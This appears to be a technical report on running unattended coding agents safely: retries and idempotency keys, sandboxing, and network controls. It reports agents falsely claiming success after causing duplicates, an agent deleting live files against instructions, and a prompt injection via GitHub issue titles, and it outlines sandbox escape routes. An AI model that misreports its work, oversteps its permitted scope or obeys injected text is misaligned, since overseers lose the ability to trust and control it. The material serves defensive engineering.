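If reliability here means the share of runs that finish, about four of the 40 upgrades would fail at one nine (90%) and, on average, fewer than one at two nines (99%). Ma doesn't define the measure, and the figures are Cursor's own. They are still better evidence for durable execution than a seller's description, because Cursor is the customer.

Cursor also shortened its workflows. Each one used to last as long as the agent did, but now ends after a single task, which makes it easier to change versions. Conversations have their own append-only storage. When a step fails partway through its output and runs again, the new output replaces the old on the user's screen.

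Both designs keep the loop and the conversation off the machine that runs the code. The main difference is that Anthropic built its own log and leaves some recovery decisions to the model, while Cursor uses a general workflow engine to manage retries. An existing engine is probably less work for a team with 40 jobs a night, because with only a session log, the team would have to build something to detect when a harness has died.

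Neither a log nor a workflow engine preserves everything on the machine. In *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, Cursor user durden reported in June 2026 that an agent had lost its virtual machine during a bulk data import through an API. Cursor's staff confirmed that the machine had failed and that the system had rebuilt it from a snapshot. The conversation and committed Git work survived, but the terminal sessions, the running import, and uncommitted files were lost. Another of durden's agents lost its machine twice on 6 July, and the output files disappeared too.

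According to durden, the agent in the June incident was oblivious to what had happened. This is a problem because a restored conversation may mention files that no longer exist. Anthropic's design at least gives the model an error when the container dies. Cursor's staff advised committing often and saving the progress of bulk jobs so they can resume partway. For the library upgrades, the agent could push its branch whenever the tests pass. An import needs more than a pushed branch, because the rows it has already sent are still in the other system, and a new process that starts from the first row may send them again.

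### When a timeout hides the outcome

Suppose a job requests a staging deployment, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the deployment ran but the network lost the reply, or the request is stuck in a backlog and may still run later.

A careful agent checks before it tries again, but that may not be enough:

| Time after first request | Event |
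|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The request times out. |
| 40 seconds | The agent lists recent deployments and doesn't find its own. |
| 41 seconds | The agent sends the request again, and the deployment runs. |
| 90 seconds | The first request comes out of the backlog and runs too. |

The list was correct at 40 seconds, but staging has now received two deployments, and the second may have interrupted a test that a colleague's script started after the first.

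Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates. The first proposition concerns a request that causes a new effect each time it runs and carries no idempotency key. Suppose a recovery procedure relies only on what the agent can observe, and always completes the task within some time *T* after the timeout if the first request was lost. The same procedure will always produce a duplicate if the first request is instead delayed by more than *T* plus the lag before a new effect shows up in a check.

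The proof compares two situations. In the first, the original request is lost, so the procedure can complete the task only by sending the request again, which it does within *T*. In the second, the original request is delayed. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same answer as in the first situation, so the procedure sends the request again and both requests run.

An agent can avoid the duplicate by stopping and reporting that the outcome is unknown, but this leaves the task undone if the request was lost. If the longest possible delay is known, the agent can instead wait that long, plus any lag in the listing, after which a check is reliable. Few services publish such a limit.

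The second proposition shows that an idempotency key solves the problem if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, answers repeats with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then send the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The proof is that every copy carries the same key, so at most one has an effect, and repeating until the service acknowledges ensures that at least one does.

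In the example, the deployment at 41 seconds would run and the service would store its key. When the first request arrived at 90 seconds, the service would find the stored key and return the existing result. The service also has to keep keys long enough to catch late copies. If it deleted them after five minutes, it would carry out a copy that arrived an hour late.

### How agents behave after a timeout

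Li tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates six services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and deploying software. The models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). LIMBO injects faults into chosen requests and keeps a ledger of every effect, so a duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it. The study includes 25,930 episodes.

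With a minimal harness and no added safeguards, the six strongest models produced duplicates at these rates:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

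The strong models nearly always check before they retry. Checking works when the effect is already visible but fails when the request is late. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent has no reason to check. The choice of model made some difference for late requests, where the rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, but almost none for double deliveries.

Waiting before a retry helped only if the agent waited long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate, nearly always because they waited for the listing to catch up rather than for the late request to run. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds and had the harness wait 120 seconds and then check, each effect happened exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait achieved this in only 84% of episodes,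 and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average.

Idempotency keys worked much better. In the original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of request that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. Retrying a late request with its original key never caused a duplicate. It is therefore safer for the harness to choose the key and reuse it for every retry.

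The harness otherwise made little difference, with duplicate rates of 27–30% for the three production harnesses and 26% for the minimal one. But many client libraries automatically retry failed requests before the model receives the error. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes in which every effect happened exactly once dropped from 72% to 50%. Operators should turn off these retries for any request that is unsafe to repeat.

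Agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no listing to check. The duplicate rate was 13% for these requests and around 30% for unsafe-to-repeat requests that had a listing. Without one, the strong models usually asked a simulated on-call operator, who could see what had happened. An overnight job has no operator to ask, but it can mark the step as unknown and leave it for someone to check in the morning.

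Li's tasks included an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The instruction is worth including in every job description, but it doesn't reliably prevent duplicates.

The agents' reports are also unreliable here. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The morning check therefore has to compare the record with the outside services.

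The main limitation of simulated services is that they can't show how often these faults happen in practice. LIMBO injects the fault deliberately, so the 56% applies only to requests that are already late. Suppose one in 100 of the night's 200 outside effects times out, and a quarter of those requests are still on their way. We would then expect 200 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.28 duplicates a night, or roughly one every four nights. The 1% and the quarter are illustrative, and real figures could come only from the company's own logs. Li also chose the range of delays, and a real service may have undocumented behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. These limitations affect the rates but not the first proposition.

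### When a restored agent writes a different request

An idempotency key prevents a repeated effect only if the retry uses the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob with a randomly generated payment reference, which serves as the key. The agent then crashes, and its framework restores it from a checkpoint made before the transfer. It retries with a new reference, so the bank treats the transfer as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. If Bob controls another service that the agent uses, he can cause the crash on purpose.

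After a restart, ordinary software usually sends the same request again, but a model writes a new one, which may differ. Setting the model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but rounding in the graphics processors can still change the output. Zheng and colleagues tested the problem with Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model against a simulated bank. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The checkpoint always came just before the payment, so the experiment shows that the failure is easy to produce but not how common it is.

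The same paper collects reports of similar problems in 12 agent frameworks, including CrewAI resending emails and OpenHands repeating commits. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an old approval. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to just before the deletion, and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. The reuse worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept its own record of used approvals.

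The paper proposes logging every irreversible call and, after a restore, having a second model compare new calls with the log. If a call means the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer. If it means something different, the system would block it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this, and the second model could misjudge a call.

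The library upgrades have a simpler solution. The policy allows one pull request and one ticket comment per job, so the harness can build each key from the job's identifier and the name of the action. The key then stays the same even if the agent rewords the comment. For deployments, the key should also include the commit, because an agent may have good reason to deploy again after fixing a bug. Some services, including LIMBO's simulated billing service, reject a request that reuses a key with different content, which prevents the duplicate and alerts the harness to the difference.

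### Finding out what happened after a crash

Even when a key has prevented a duplicate, the operator may not know whether the original request succeeded. Xu (2026) tested these two problems separately in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of an agent runtime, injecting faults such as a crash just after an effect. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

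In 200 crash and replay cases on each platform, the full system never repeated an effect, whereas each of three simpler versions repeated an effect in 117 of them. The full system recorded each intended action before taking it, gave the action a fixed identity that the target service recognised, and checked with that service after a crash, a step called reconciliation. When Xu removed only reconciliation, the system still repeated no effects, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the effect had happened, so it couldn't safely finish the job.

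The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. On the slower Windows machine it handled three per second, so the night's 200 outside effects would take just over a minute. That is fast enough for coding agents, which spend far longer waiting for models and tests. The more serious drawback is that the system won't mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

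The study is a single-author preprint without peer review, and Xu also built the target service. All the trials reuse the same 24 test cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of distinct cases would. The replayed responses were identical, so the experiment did not test a restored agent that words its request differently. Xu's system computes its keys partly from the request's content, so a reworded request would get a new key.

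A harness for the library upgrades could reconcile like this:

1. Before each outside effect, save the job, the action, its content and its key.
2. Send the request, then save the result.
3. After a crash, find every saved intention that has no result.
4. Ask the outside service whether the effect exists. If it does, record it as done.
5. If it doesn't, send the request again only if the service honours the key or a repeat would be harmless.
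6. Otherwise, mark the outcome as unknown and leave it for a person.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a research system for running agents, also blocks automatic replay after an unknown outcome until a check supplies enough evidence. The paper does not claim to guarantee exactly one effect in general.

How much of this the company needs depends on the action:

| Action | If the harness repeats it | How to check after a crash |
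|---|---|---|
| Push a branch | Pushing the same commit again changes nothing | Compare the branch's latest commit |
| Open a pull request | GitHub refuses a second open one between the same branches | Look for a pull request from the job's branch |
| Comment on a ticket | Usually adds a second comment | Include the job's identifier in the comment and search for it |
| Deploy to staging | Starts another deployment unless the service accepts a key | List deployments of that commit |
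| Save an email draft | Adds a second draft, which the person sending them can delete | Search the drafts for the job's identifier |

The deployment is the hard one to retry without repeating its effects. If the company runs its own deployment service, adding support for keys is probably worth the effort. Until then, a deployment that has timed out and doesn't appear in the list should wait for someone to look at it in the morning.

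## Isolating the code the agent runs

The company can leave 9,800 of the night's 10,000 tool calls unreviewed only if the sandbox contains their effects. A test run executes the new payment library, the packages it depends on and any script the agent wrote earlier, and nobody at the company has read most of that code. How well a sandbox contains this code depends mainly on what the code shares with the rest of the machine, especially the operating system's kernel.

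### What the kernel does and why sharing it matters

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the disk, the network and the memory, and other programs ask it for access through system calls. When a test opens a configuration file, this happens:

1. The test makes a system call that names the file.
2. The processor switches to the kernel, which has full control of the machine.
3. The kernel checks whether the test may open the file.
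4. If so, the kernel opens it and gives the test a handle for reading it. Otherwise the test gets an error.

shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them. A bug in that code may let a program get around the check in step 3. Programs on the same kernel also share its network code, file caches and memory management, so one bug can expose all of them. If the 40 upgrades run on one kernel, a malicious package in one job could use such a bug to reach the other 39 jobs and the workers that run them.

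### Operating-system rules on one process

The lightest form of isolation keeps the shared kernel and restricts one process and everything it starts. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a process with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to chosen files. Seccomp filters system calls and can block, for example, those that open network connections. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each access against a written profile.

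Local coding agents mostly use these tools. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock and seccomp on Linux, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Claude Code uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. If a test in the payment service tries to write to the developer's SSH keys, the kernel blocks the write and the command returns a failure to the agent.

Windows had no ready equivalent, so OpenAI built one. According to Wiesen, Codex runs commands under separate Windows accounts that it creates for the purpose. Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on a short list have permission. One identity on the list exists only for the sandbox, and Codex gives it write access to the working folder, except for `.git` and the subfolders that hold the agents' settings, `.codex` and `.agents`.

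These rules mostly limit what commands can write. Codex's default mode still lets them read files almost anywhere on the machine, so a password in another folder is safe only if the code can't send it out. The code also shares the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can escape the rules.

The rules may also cover less of the agent than an operator expects. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The tools that read and edit files run outside it, under separate permission rules. Hooks (scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) and local tool servers run on the host without restriction. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. It offers a separate sandbox runtime, still in beta, that applies the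 same kind of rules to the whole Claude Code process.

### Containers

A container makes a group of processes appear to have their own machine. Docker and similar programs build containers from several kernel features. Namespaces give the processes their own file system, process list and network interfaces. Control groups cap their processor time, memory and number of processes. A seccomp filter blocks some system calls, 40 to 50 of them in Docker's default settings.

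A test in one container can't access another job's files or stop its processes, and a runaway test can't use up the host's memory, so containers protect well against accidents. But code in a container can still make about 300 system calls to the host's kernel, and hostile code could escape by exploiting a bug in the kernel code that handles them.

The software that sets up the container also has to be secure. Runc is the standard program for starting containers. In January 2024 and again in 2025, developers disclosed flaws in runc that gave code in a container access to protected parts of the host's file system. Operators who use containers have to promptly install fixes for both runc and the kernel.

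Operators also weaken container isolation themselves. Some turn on Docker's privileged mode, which removes the system-call filter and most other restrictions, to make one nested tool work. Coding agents often need to build and start containers for their tests, so operators may also be tempted to connect the agent to the host's own Docker service. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this would give the agent full access to the host.

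### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program without special powers over the machine, written in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. When a test opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and the Sentry answers it. If the file is on the host, a separate process, the Gofer, fetches it.

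The Sentry implements around 200 Linux system calls itself and needs only about 70 of the host's. Hostile code therefore has to exploit a bug in the Sentry and then a second one it can reach through those 70 calls. gVisor has had its own security flaws, but it has much less code to check than the Linux kernel.

In a deployment at Ant, a system call intercepted by gVisor took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call (gVisor, 2021). At that rate, a test suite that makes ten million calls would take about seven seconds longer. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, announced a faster way to intercept calls, which has since become the default, so the 2021 figure is probably too high for a current installation.

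Pure computation runs at full speed because gVisor doesn't intercept the program's ordinary instructions. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports the worst results for programs that do little work per system call, such as a web server handing out small files. Many coding jobs open thousands of small files when they install packages, so they may slow down more than one would expect from the seven seconds.

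For a coding agent, gVisor's incompatibilities with Linux can be a bigger problem than its slower speed. A gVisor post about running tens of thousands of software-engineering tasks lists several causes of failure that don't occur in an ordinary container. A system call may behave slightly differently, a system file may be missing, or slower calls may expose a timing bug in the program under test. An agent could easily misdiagnose such a failure and change correct code.

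### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, so a program that takes over the guest kernel still controls only the guest. To escape the guest, it has to break either the processor's separation or the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that supplies the guest with a disk and a network card.

A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the hardware a traditional one imitates. The best-known monitor for microVMs is Firecracker. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a way for Amazon Web Services to run many customers' short programs. AWS lists the imitated devices as a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Fewer devices mean less code for an attacker to probe. Firecracker also includes a "jailer" that confines the monitor with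 namespaces, control groups and a seccomp filter, so a program that breaks out of the guest still faces another barrier.

The guest shares the physical machine, the monitor and the host kernel's virtualisation code with other guests. It can run nearly any Linux software, including its own Docker service. But Firecracker doesn't support GPUs or other accelerators, so tests that need them require a different monitor, such as Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU. Disk and network access are also slower than on the host. In notes on the Firecracker paper, Lin gives a network speed of about 15 gigabits per second in the guest, compared with 44 on the host.

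### What each form costs

| Form | Start-up | Extra memory | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | That of an ordinary process | Almost none | Tools that write caches or settings outside the permitted folders |
| Container | Mostly Docker's own set-up time | Almost none | Tests that start other containers |
| gVisor | Mostly Docker's own set-up time | Small and mostly fixed | Programs that need an unsupported system call |
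| Firecracker microVM | Up to 125 milliseconds | About 3 MB, plus the guest's memory | Tests that need a graphics processor |

The entries for operating-system rules and containers follow from their design, since neither starts a second kernel. These entries also exclude setup. On Windows, for example, Codex has to set permissions throughout the working folder before it runs its first command, and Wiesen says this can be slow for some projects.

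Firecracker's specification guarantees a startup time of 125 milliseconds, as quoted in jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021). This covers only the time until the guest starts its first process, before it has copied a repository or installed a package. The same post reports startup times of about a minute for a rented cloud machine and at least 20 seconds for QEMU, though its author couldn't explain why QEMU took so long. Lin's notes put Firecracker's slowest starts at about 146 milliseconds with 50 guests starting at once, a difference nobody would notice in a 90-minute job.

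Installing packages takes far longer than starting the guest. A platform can avoid most of that wait by installing the packages in one guest, saving its state and restoring copies for later jobs. It has to save the state before any agent works in the guest, or every copy could inherit whatever the agent left behind.

Memory is the real cost of microVMs, and nearly all of it belongs to the guest. Suppose each upgrade needs a guest with 4 GB (an illustrative figure):

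- All 40 guests at once: 40 × 4 GB = 160 GB.
- Firecracker's own share: 40 × 3 MB = 120 MB, or less than 0.1% of that.
- QEMU's share, at Lin's figure of 131 MB per guest: about 5.2 GB, or 3%.
- Ten guests at a time: 10 × 4 GB = 40 GB.

The company can therefore save far more memory by running fewer jobs at once than by choosing a monitor that uses less memory. Firecracker's 3 MB matters to a cloud provider with thousands of tiny guests. LWN describes a demonstration with 4,000 guests on a machine with 512 GB, or about 128 MB per guest.

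The guests' memory limits can also add up to more than the host has, because Firecracker takes memory only when a guest first uses it. If the upgrades used 1.5 GB each on average, all 40 would fit into 60 GB. But they all run similar test suites and may well reach peak memory use at the same time. The host would then run out of memory and could lose several jobs at once, so it seems wiser to reserve the full 4 GB for each guest overnight.

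### Why a laptop and a shared cloud need different answers

On a developer's laptop, the agent works on the developer's own files with the developer's own tools. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a throwaway virtual machine from Microsoft, and Wiesen acknowledges that it provides much stronger isolation. OpenAI rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's real project, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox. Operating-system rules fit this use well because they let the agent edit the project in place while keeping it from changing most other files.

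According to shayon.dev, the main danger on a laptop is a helpful but careless agent, and a determined attacker who can already run code there may get past such rules. That seems to understate the risk for an agent that reads web pages and installs packages, since prompt injection or a malicious package can bring the attacker's code to the laptop. The rules are still a reasonable compromise while the developer is watching and the kernel is up to date, but they are a poor choice for an agent left alone overnight on a machine full of private files.

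Docker Sandboxes offer a stronger option for the same laptop. Each agent gets a microVM with its own kernel and its own Docker service, so it can build containers without touching the host's. The user chooses how the agent gets the project:

- With a direct mount, the agent edits the files on the host. The command `sbx run` does this by default.
- In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can only read the original. Its changes reach the host when the user fetches them.
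- Without a mount, the guest receives no project files from the host at all.

The default removes much of the protection, because a microVM can't protect files that the host shares with write access. Clone mode protects those files from changes, but the agent can still read the whole project folder, including files that Git ignores, such as an `.env` file containing passwords.

In a shared cloud, code from many customers runs on the same hardware, and one customer's agent may run code written to attack the others. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that containers are unfit for this, because one compromised session could reach every other container's files, credentials and connections. Cognition spent more than a year building its own microVM system for its coding agent, Devin.

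The argument is sound, but to reach the other containers an attacker must also find a usable flaw in the kernel or the container software. Cognition doesn't say how often that happens. It also sells Devin to companies that might otherwise build their own agent service, so it benefits if the job looks difficult. Docker is likewise describing its own product, and much of the published data on Firecracker and gVisor comes from their developers. Cognition presents a separate kernel for each job as the industry consensus, whereas shayon.dev, which isn't selling such a product in its article, describes both gVisor and microVMs as defensible for untrusted code.

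Cognition also objects that containers can't reliably save their full state while an agent waits hours for a review. Its microVMs can save theirs, including memory and running processes. Cognition says this matters little for bounded work such as dependency upgrades, which an agent can complete in one pass.

The company in the example falls between the two situations. All 40 jobs belong to it, so no stranger's agent runs beside them. But each job installs outside packages, and a breakout could reach the other jobs and the worker's credentials. Either gVisor or a microVM would be sensible. To choose, the company could run a few services' existing tests in both before involving any agent. If the tests start containers or behave differently under gVisor, a microVM is the easier option.

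The cloud provider may limit the choice of isolation method. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares the three largest managed services for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Google's service offers agent sandboxes based on gVisor, and Microsoft's can run a group of containers in a small virtual machine. Amazon's has no managed option, so its customers must install and update the isolation software themselves.

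### Setting up the environment for one upgrade

Podala Narasimha's reference design includes a complete sandbox definition for Kubernetes. The code runs under gVisor or in a small virtual machine, without administrator rights and without a token for the cluster. Its system files are read-only, and it can write only to a scratch folder. It gets one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 512 MB of disk space. The paper reports no measurements of attacks or costs, so it is a design to test rather than evidence that the design works. An upgrade job would need more memory and disk, but could otherwise follow it closely:

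1. Build one clean image with the programming language, test tools and common packages, and identify it by a cryptographic hash so that nobody can quietly replace it.
2. For every attempt, start a fresh environment from that image and copy the service's repository into it. Don't mount anybody's working folder.
3. Make the repository copy and a scratch folder writable, and everything else read-only.
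4. Inside the copy, protect Git's hooks and configuration, the agent's own settings and the files that control automated builds.
5. Set limits on processor time, memory, disk space and number of processes. Have the worker enforce the time limit from outside, where the agent's code can't change it.
6. Test the boundary, and start the agent only if every test gives the expected result.
7. When the job ends, save the branch and the logs outside the environment and destroy the rest. If the job failed, a snapshot of its files may help the investigation.

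A retry should also get a new environment and continue from the last pushed branch. If it reused the old one, a package that had tampered with the test tools during the first attempt would still be there for the second.

In step 4, making the whole `.git` folder read-only would stop the agent from committing its work. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes only to the hooks and the configuration file, along with several files that Claude Code or the shell reads at start-up. On Linux, the runtime builds this list once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover repositories that appear later. The worker therefore has to copy the repository before starting the runtime.

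An agent with administrator rights inside the guest can undo step 4. Docker gives its agents these rights and relies on the microVM to protect the host. The rights let an agent remove any write protection set inside the guest, but not a read-only mount that the host enforces. The company should withhold administrator rights from the agent or keep the protected files on such a mount.

The test in step 6 matters because a sandbox can start normally with the wrong settings. For example, if the settings file for Anthropic's runtime is missing from its default location, the runtime still starts, using strict built-in rules. Anthropic warns users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings have loaded. A missing file would probably just make the upgrade fail, but a valid file that permits too much is more dangerous because everything would appear to work.

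| Test before the agent starts | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Create a file in the repository copy | Succeeds |
| Create a file in a system folder | Fails |
| Change a Git hook | Fails |
| Read a dummy secret stored on the host | Fails |
| Contact a web address that the job doesn't need | Fails |
| Use more memory than the limit | The system stops the process |

The first test catches a sandbox that blocks everything, which would pass most of the other tests. The worker should run the file tests through both the shell and the agent's editing tool, since different rules may apply to each. If any result is wrong, the worker destroys the environment and reports the job as failed, without starting the agent.

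### How a permitted path can lead outside

In September 2026, an agent followed Windows junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, even though the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy, so it wrote a Python script to delete that copy.

According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script had a safeguard meant to keep it from following symbolic links, the best-known kind of pointer from one folder to another. But junctions are a different kind of pointer, so the safeguard didn't stop the script from following them. Of the 55,550 files it removed, only 7,332 belonged to the test copy.

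The reports all go back to one Reddit post by the developer, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has "allegedly" in its headline. The details may be wrong, but a file's path doesn't always show where the file is. A rule that permits everything under `test-copy` can therefore permit changes to live data if it checks only the text of the path.

A sandbox should instead check where each path leads at the moment of access. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, and Docker Sandboxes don't follow symbolic links that point outside the shared folder. But Docker acknowledges a gap with hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. If one name is inside a directly mounted folder and the other is outside, Docker's file rules don't stop the agent from changing the file through the first.

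It is safer to keep live files out of the agent's environment than to rely on a path check. Even a perfect check would have helped the developer only if the live files were outside the folder the agent was allowed to change. In the upgrade jobs, each environment holds a fresh copy of one repository, so a script that follows a stray link reaches either read-only system files or nothing. The originals are on the Git server, so deletions inside the sandbox can't affect them.

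### What isolation doesn't protect

The agent needs write access to the project, so a sandbox can't protect the project's files from it. Some of these files run code later, on other machines. A build file runs when a colleague compiles the service, and an editor's settings may start a program as soon as they open the folder. If an agent writes a harmful command into one of these files, the command runs outside the sandbox with the colleague's permissions.

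Docker advises people to treat such files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. With a direct mount, reading the diff isn't enough, because Git hooks don't appear in it. The upgrade jobs avoid that problem because pushing a branch doesn't copy its hooks. However, a pushed branch can include changes to the files that control automated builds, and these may run as soon as the branch arrives. The server that receives the 40 branches should therefore reject changes to those files, or hold them for a person to review, before any build starts.

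Isolation alone doesn't keep data private. The harness sends whatever the agent reads to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox. If the network is open, code that can't escape from a microVM can still send out every file it can read.

The sandbox also doesn't ensure that the upgrade is correct. If the new payment library expects amounts in cents and the agent's code passes them in euros, the deployed code will charge customers a hundredth of the price, even though it stayed within its folder, used little memory and may have passed every test the agent wrote for it.

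## Limiting network access and keeping credentials out of reach

Code that can't escape its sandbox can still do harm over the network or with the job's credentials. Each of the 40 upgrade jobs needs network access and credentials to install the new payment library, push a branch and deploy to staging. The operator has to decide which servers the code can contact, and how a job can use its credentials without letting the code copy them.

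### Why file and network limits depend on each other

If a sandbox blocks all writes outside the repository copy but leaves the network open, a malicious package can still send out the service's source code, including any password someone left in it.

If the network is restricted but the code can write anywhere on the machine, it can edit a script that another program later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. In Claude Code, that script could be a hook. Anthropic therefore says that a sandbox must limit both network and filesystem access to be effective.

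### How one request leaves the sandbox

OpenAI and Anthropic both put a proxy between the agent's commands and the internet. A proxy receives requests and forwards the ones its rules permit. When a job downloads the payment library, this happens:

1. The installer asks for a connection to the registry, the server that hosts the packages. In Anthropic's design, the sandbox's only way out is a local socket that leads to a proxy outside it.
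2. The proxy compares the registry's domain with its rules.
3. If the rules allow the domain, the proxy forwards the request. If they block it, the proxy refuses. If they don't mention it, Claude Code asks the user, and OpenAI's policy likewise requires approval.
4. The registry's reply comes back through the proxy.

Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, code inside can't change its rules. A program that ignores the proxy gets no connection at all.

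The settings that OpenAI published for its own engineers allow Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's domains, and block Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Unlisted domains already need approval, but blocking Pastebin outright prevents a tired user or a mistaken reviewer from approving it. In an overnight run, the proxy should refuse unfamiliar domains and list them for review in the morning.

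Programs usually look up a server's address through DNS, the internet's directory of names, before connecting to it, and these lookups can carry data out. Docker applies its network policy to DNS lookups as well as web requests. It also blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command. UDP, which many non-web programs use, is off unless the user enables it.

### How much of the internet a job needs

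| Setting | What the code can reach | Package installation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the sandbox | Works only for packages already in the image | Secrets can still leave in the finished branch |
| Cached web content | Stored copies of web pages | Needs another source, because the cache only supplies pages to read | A stored page may contain planted instructions |
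| Allowed domains | Listed servers | Works if the list covers every server the installer uses | Listed servers can carry data out or deliver hostile code |
| Open access | Everything | Works | Anything the code can read can leave |

An operator can combine these settings. For example, OpenAI's engineers get web content only from OpenAI's cache, while the proxy handles other network requests. An agent can then read the payment library's migration guide without contacting the site that hosts it, so the request can't carry data to that site. But the cached copy may be older than the library's latest release.

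The 40 upgrades all need the same library, so they don't need the public registry during the night. The company could prepare the packages in advance:

1. In the afternoon, a separate worker with no secrets downloads the library and its dependencies to a mirror, the company's own copy of the packages it uses.
2. The worker records a hash of each package, as the company does for the sandbox image.
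3. At night, the proxy lets the jobs reach only the mirror and the few services they need for their outside effects.
4. If an upgrade needs a package that the mirror lacks, the installation fails and the job records the package's name for a person to check.

Some upgrades will stop at step 4 and wait until morning. That delay seems acceptable, because otherwise an agent could add a package nobody had chosen and run it immediately.

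### What an allowed domain still lets through

A domain rule limits which servers the code can reach, but not whose account it uses there. If the proxy allows GitHub, a malicious package can send the company's code to an attacker's repository. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can read the domain but not which repository the request is for. To check the repository, the proxy has to decrypt the request or handle Git connections itself.

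In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026), the malicious version stole passwords and tokens from developers' machines, including secrets in Claude Code's settings. Some of its traffic went through GitHub, so a network allowlist that included GitHub would have let that traffic through. The maintainers traced the attack to a colleague's leaked GitHub credentials. They released a clean version and told affected users to replace every credential their machines could reach.

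An allowed registry can also deliver hostile code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, that stole secrets and gave attackers access to cryptocurrency wallets. The package was added to an automated trading program in February 2026, in a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author. The co-author label shows that the model took part in the commit, but not whether the model or a person chose the package.

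One defence is to install only software versions that have been public for some time, perhaps a week. A one-week delay would have kept out the malicious Nx Console release, which was available for only 11 minutes. It would also have kept out a malicious package described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which a Claude model published to PyPI, the main Python registry, during a faulty security test. That package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

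A delay would have done much less against the npm campaign, which lasted seven months and involved more than 60 packages. It also holds up security fixes, so a person should be able to make exceptions. The attacks have continued. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported another compromised package, whose code could steal credentials and spread by republishing other packages.

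### When strangers can write to the agent

The project behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, used Claude to automatically read and answer each new issue on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this assistant had far more permissions than it needed. Anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions in an issue's title that could lead the assistant to run commands and expose the tokens Cline used to publish releases.

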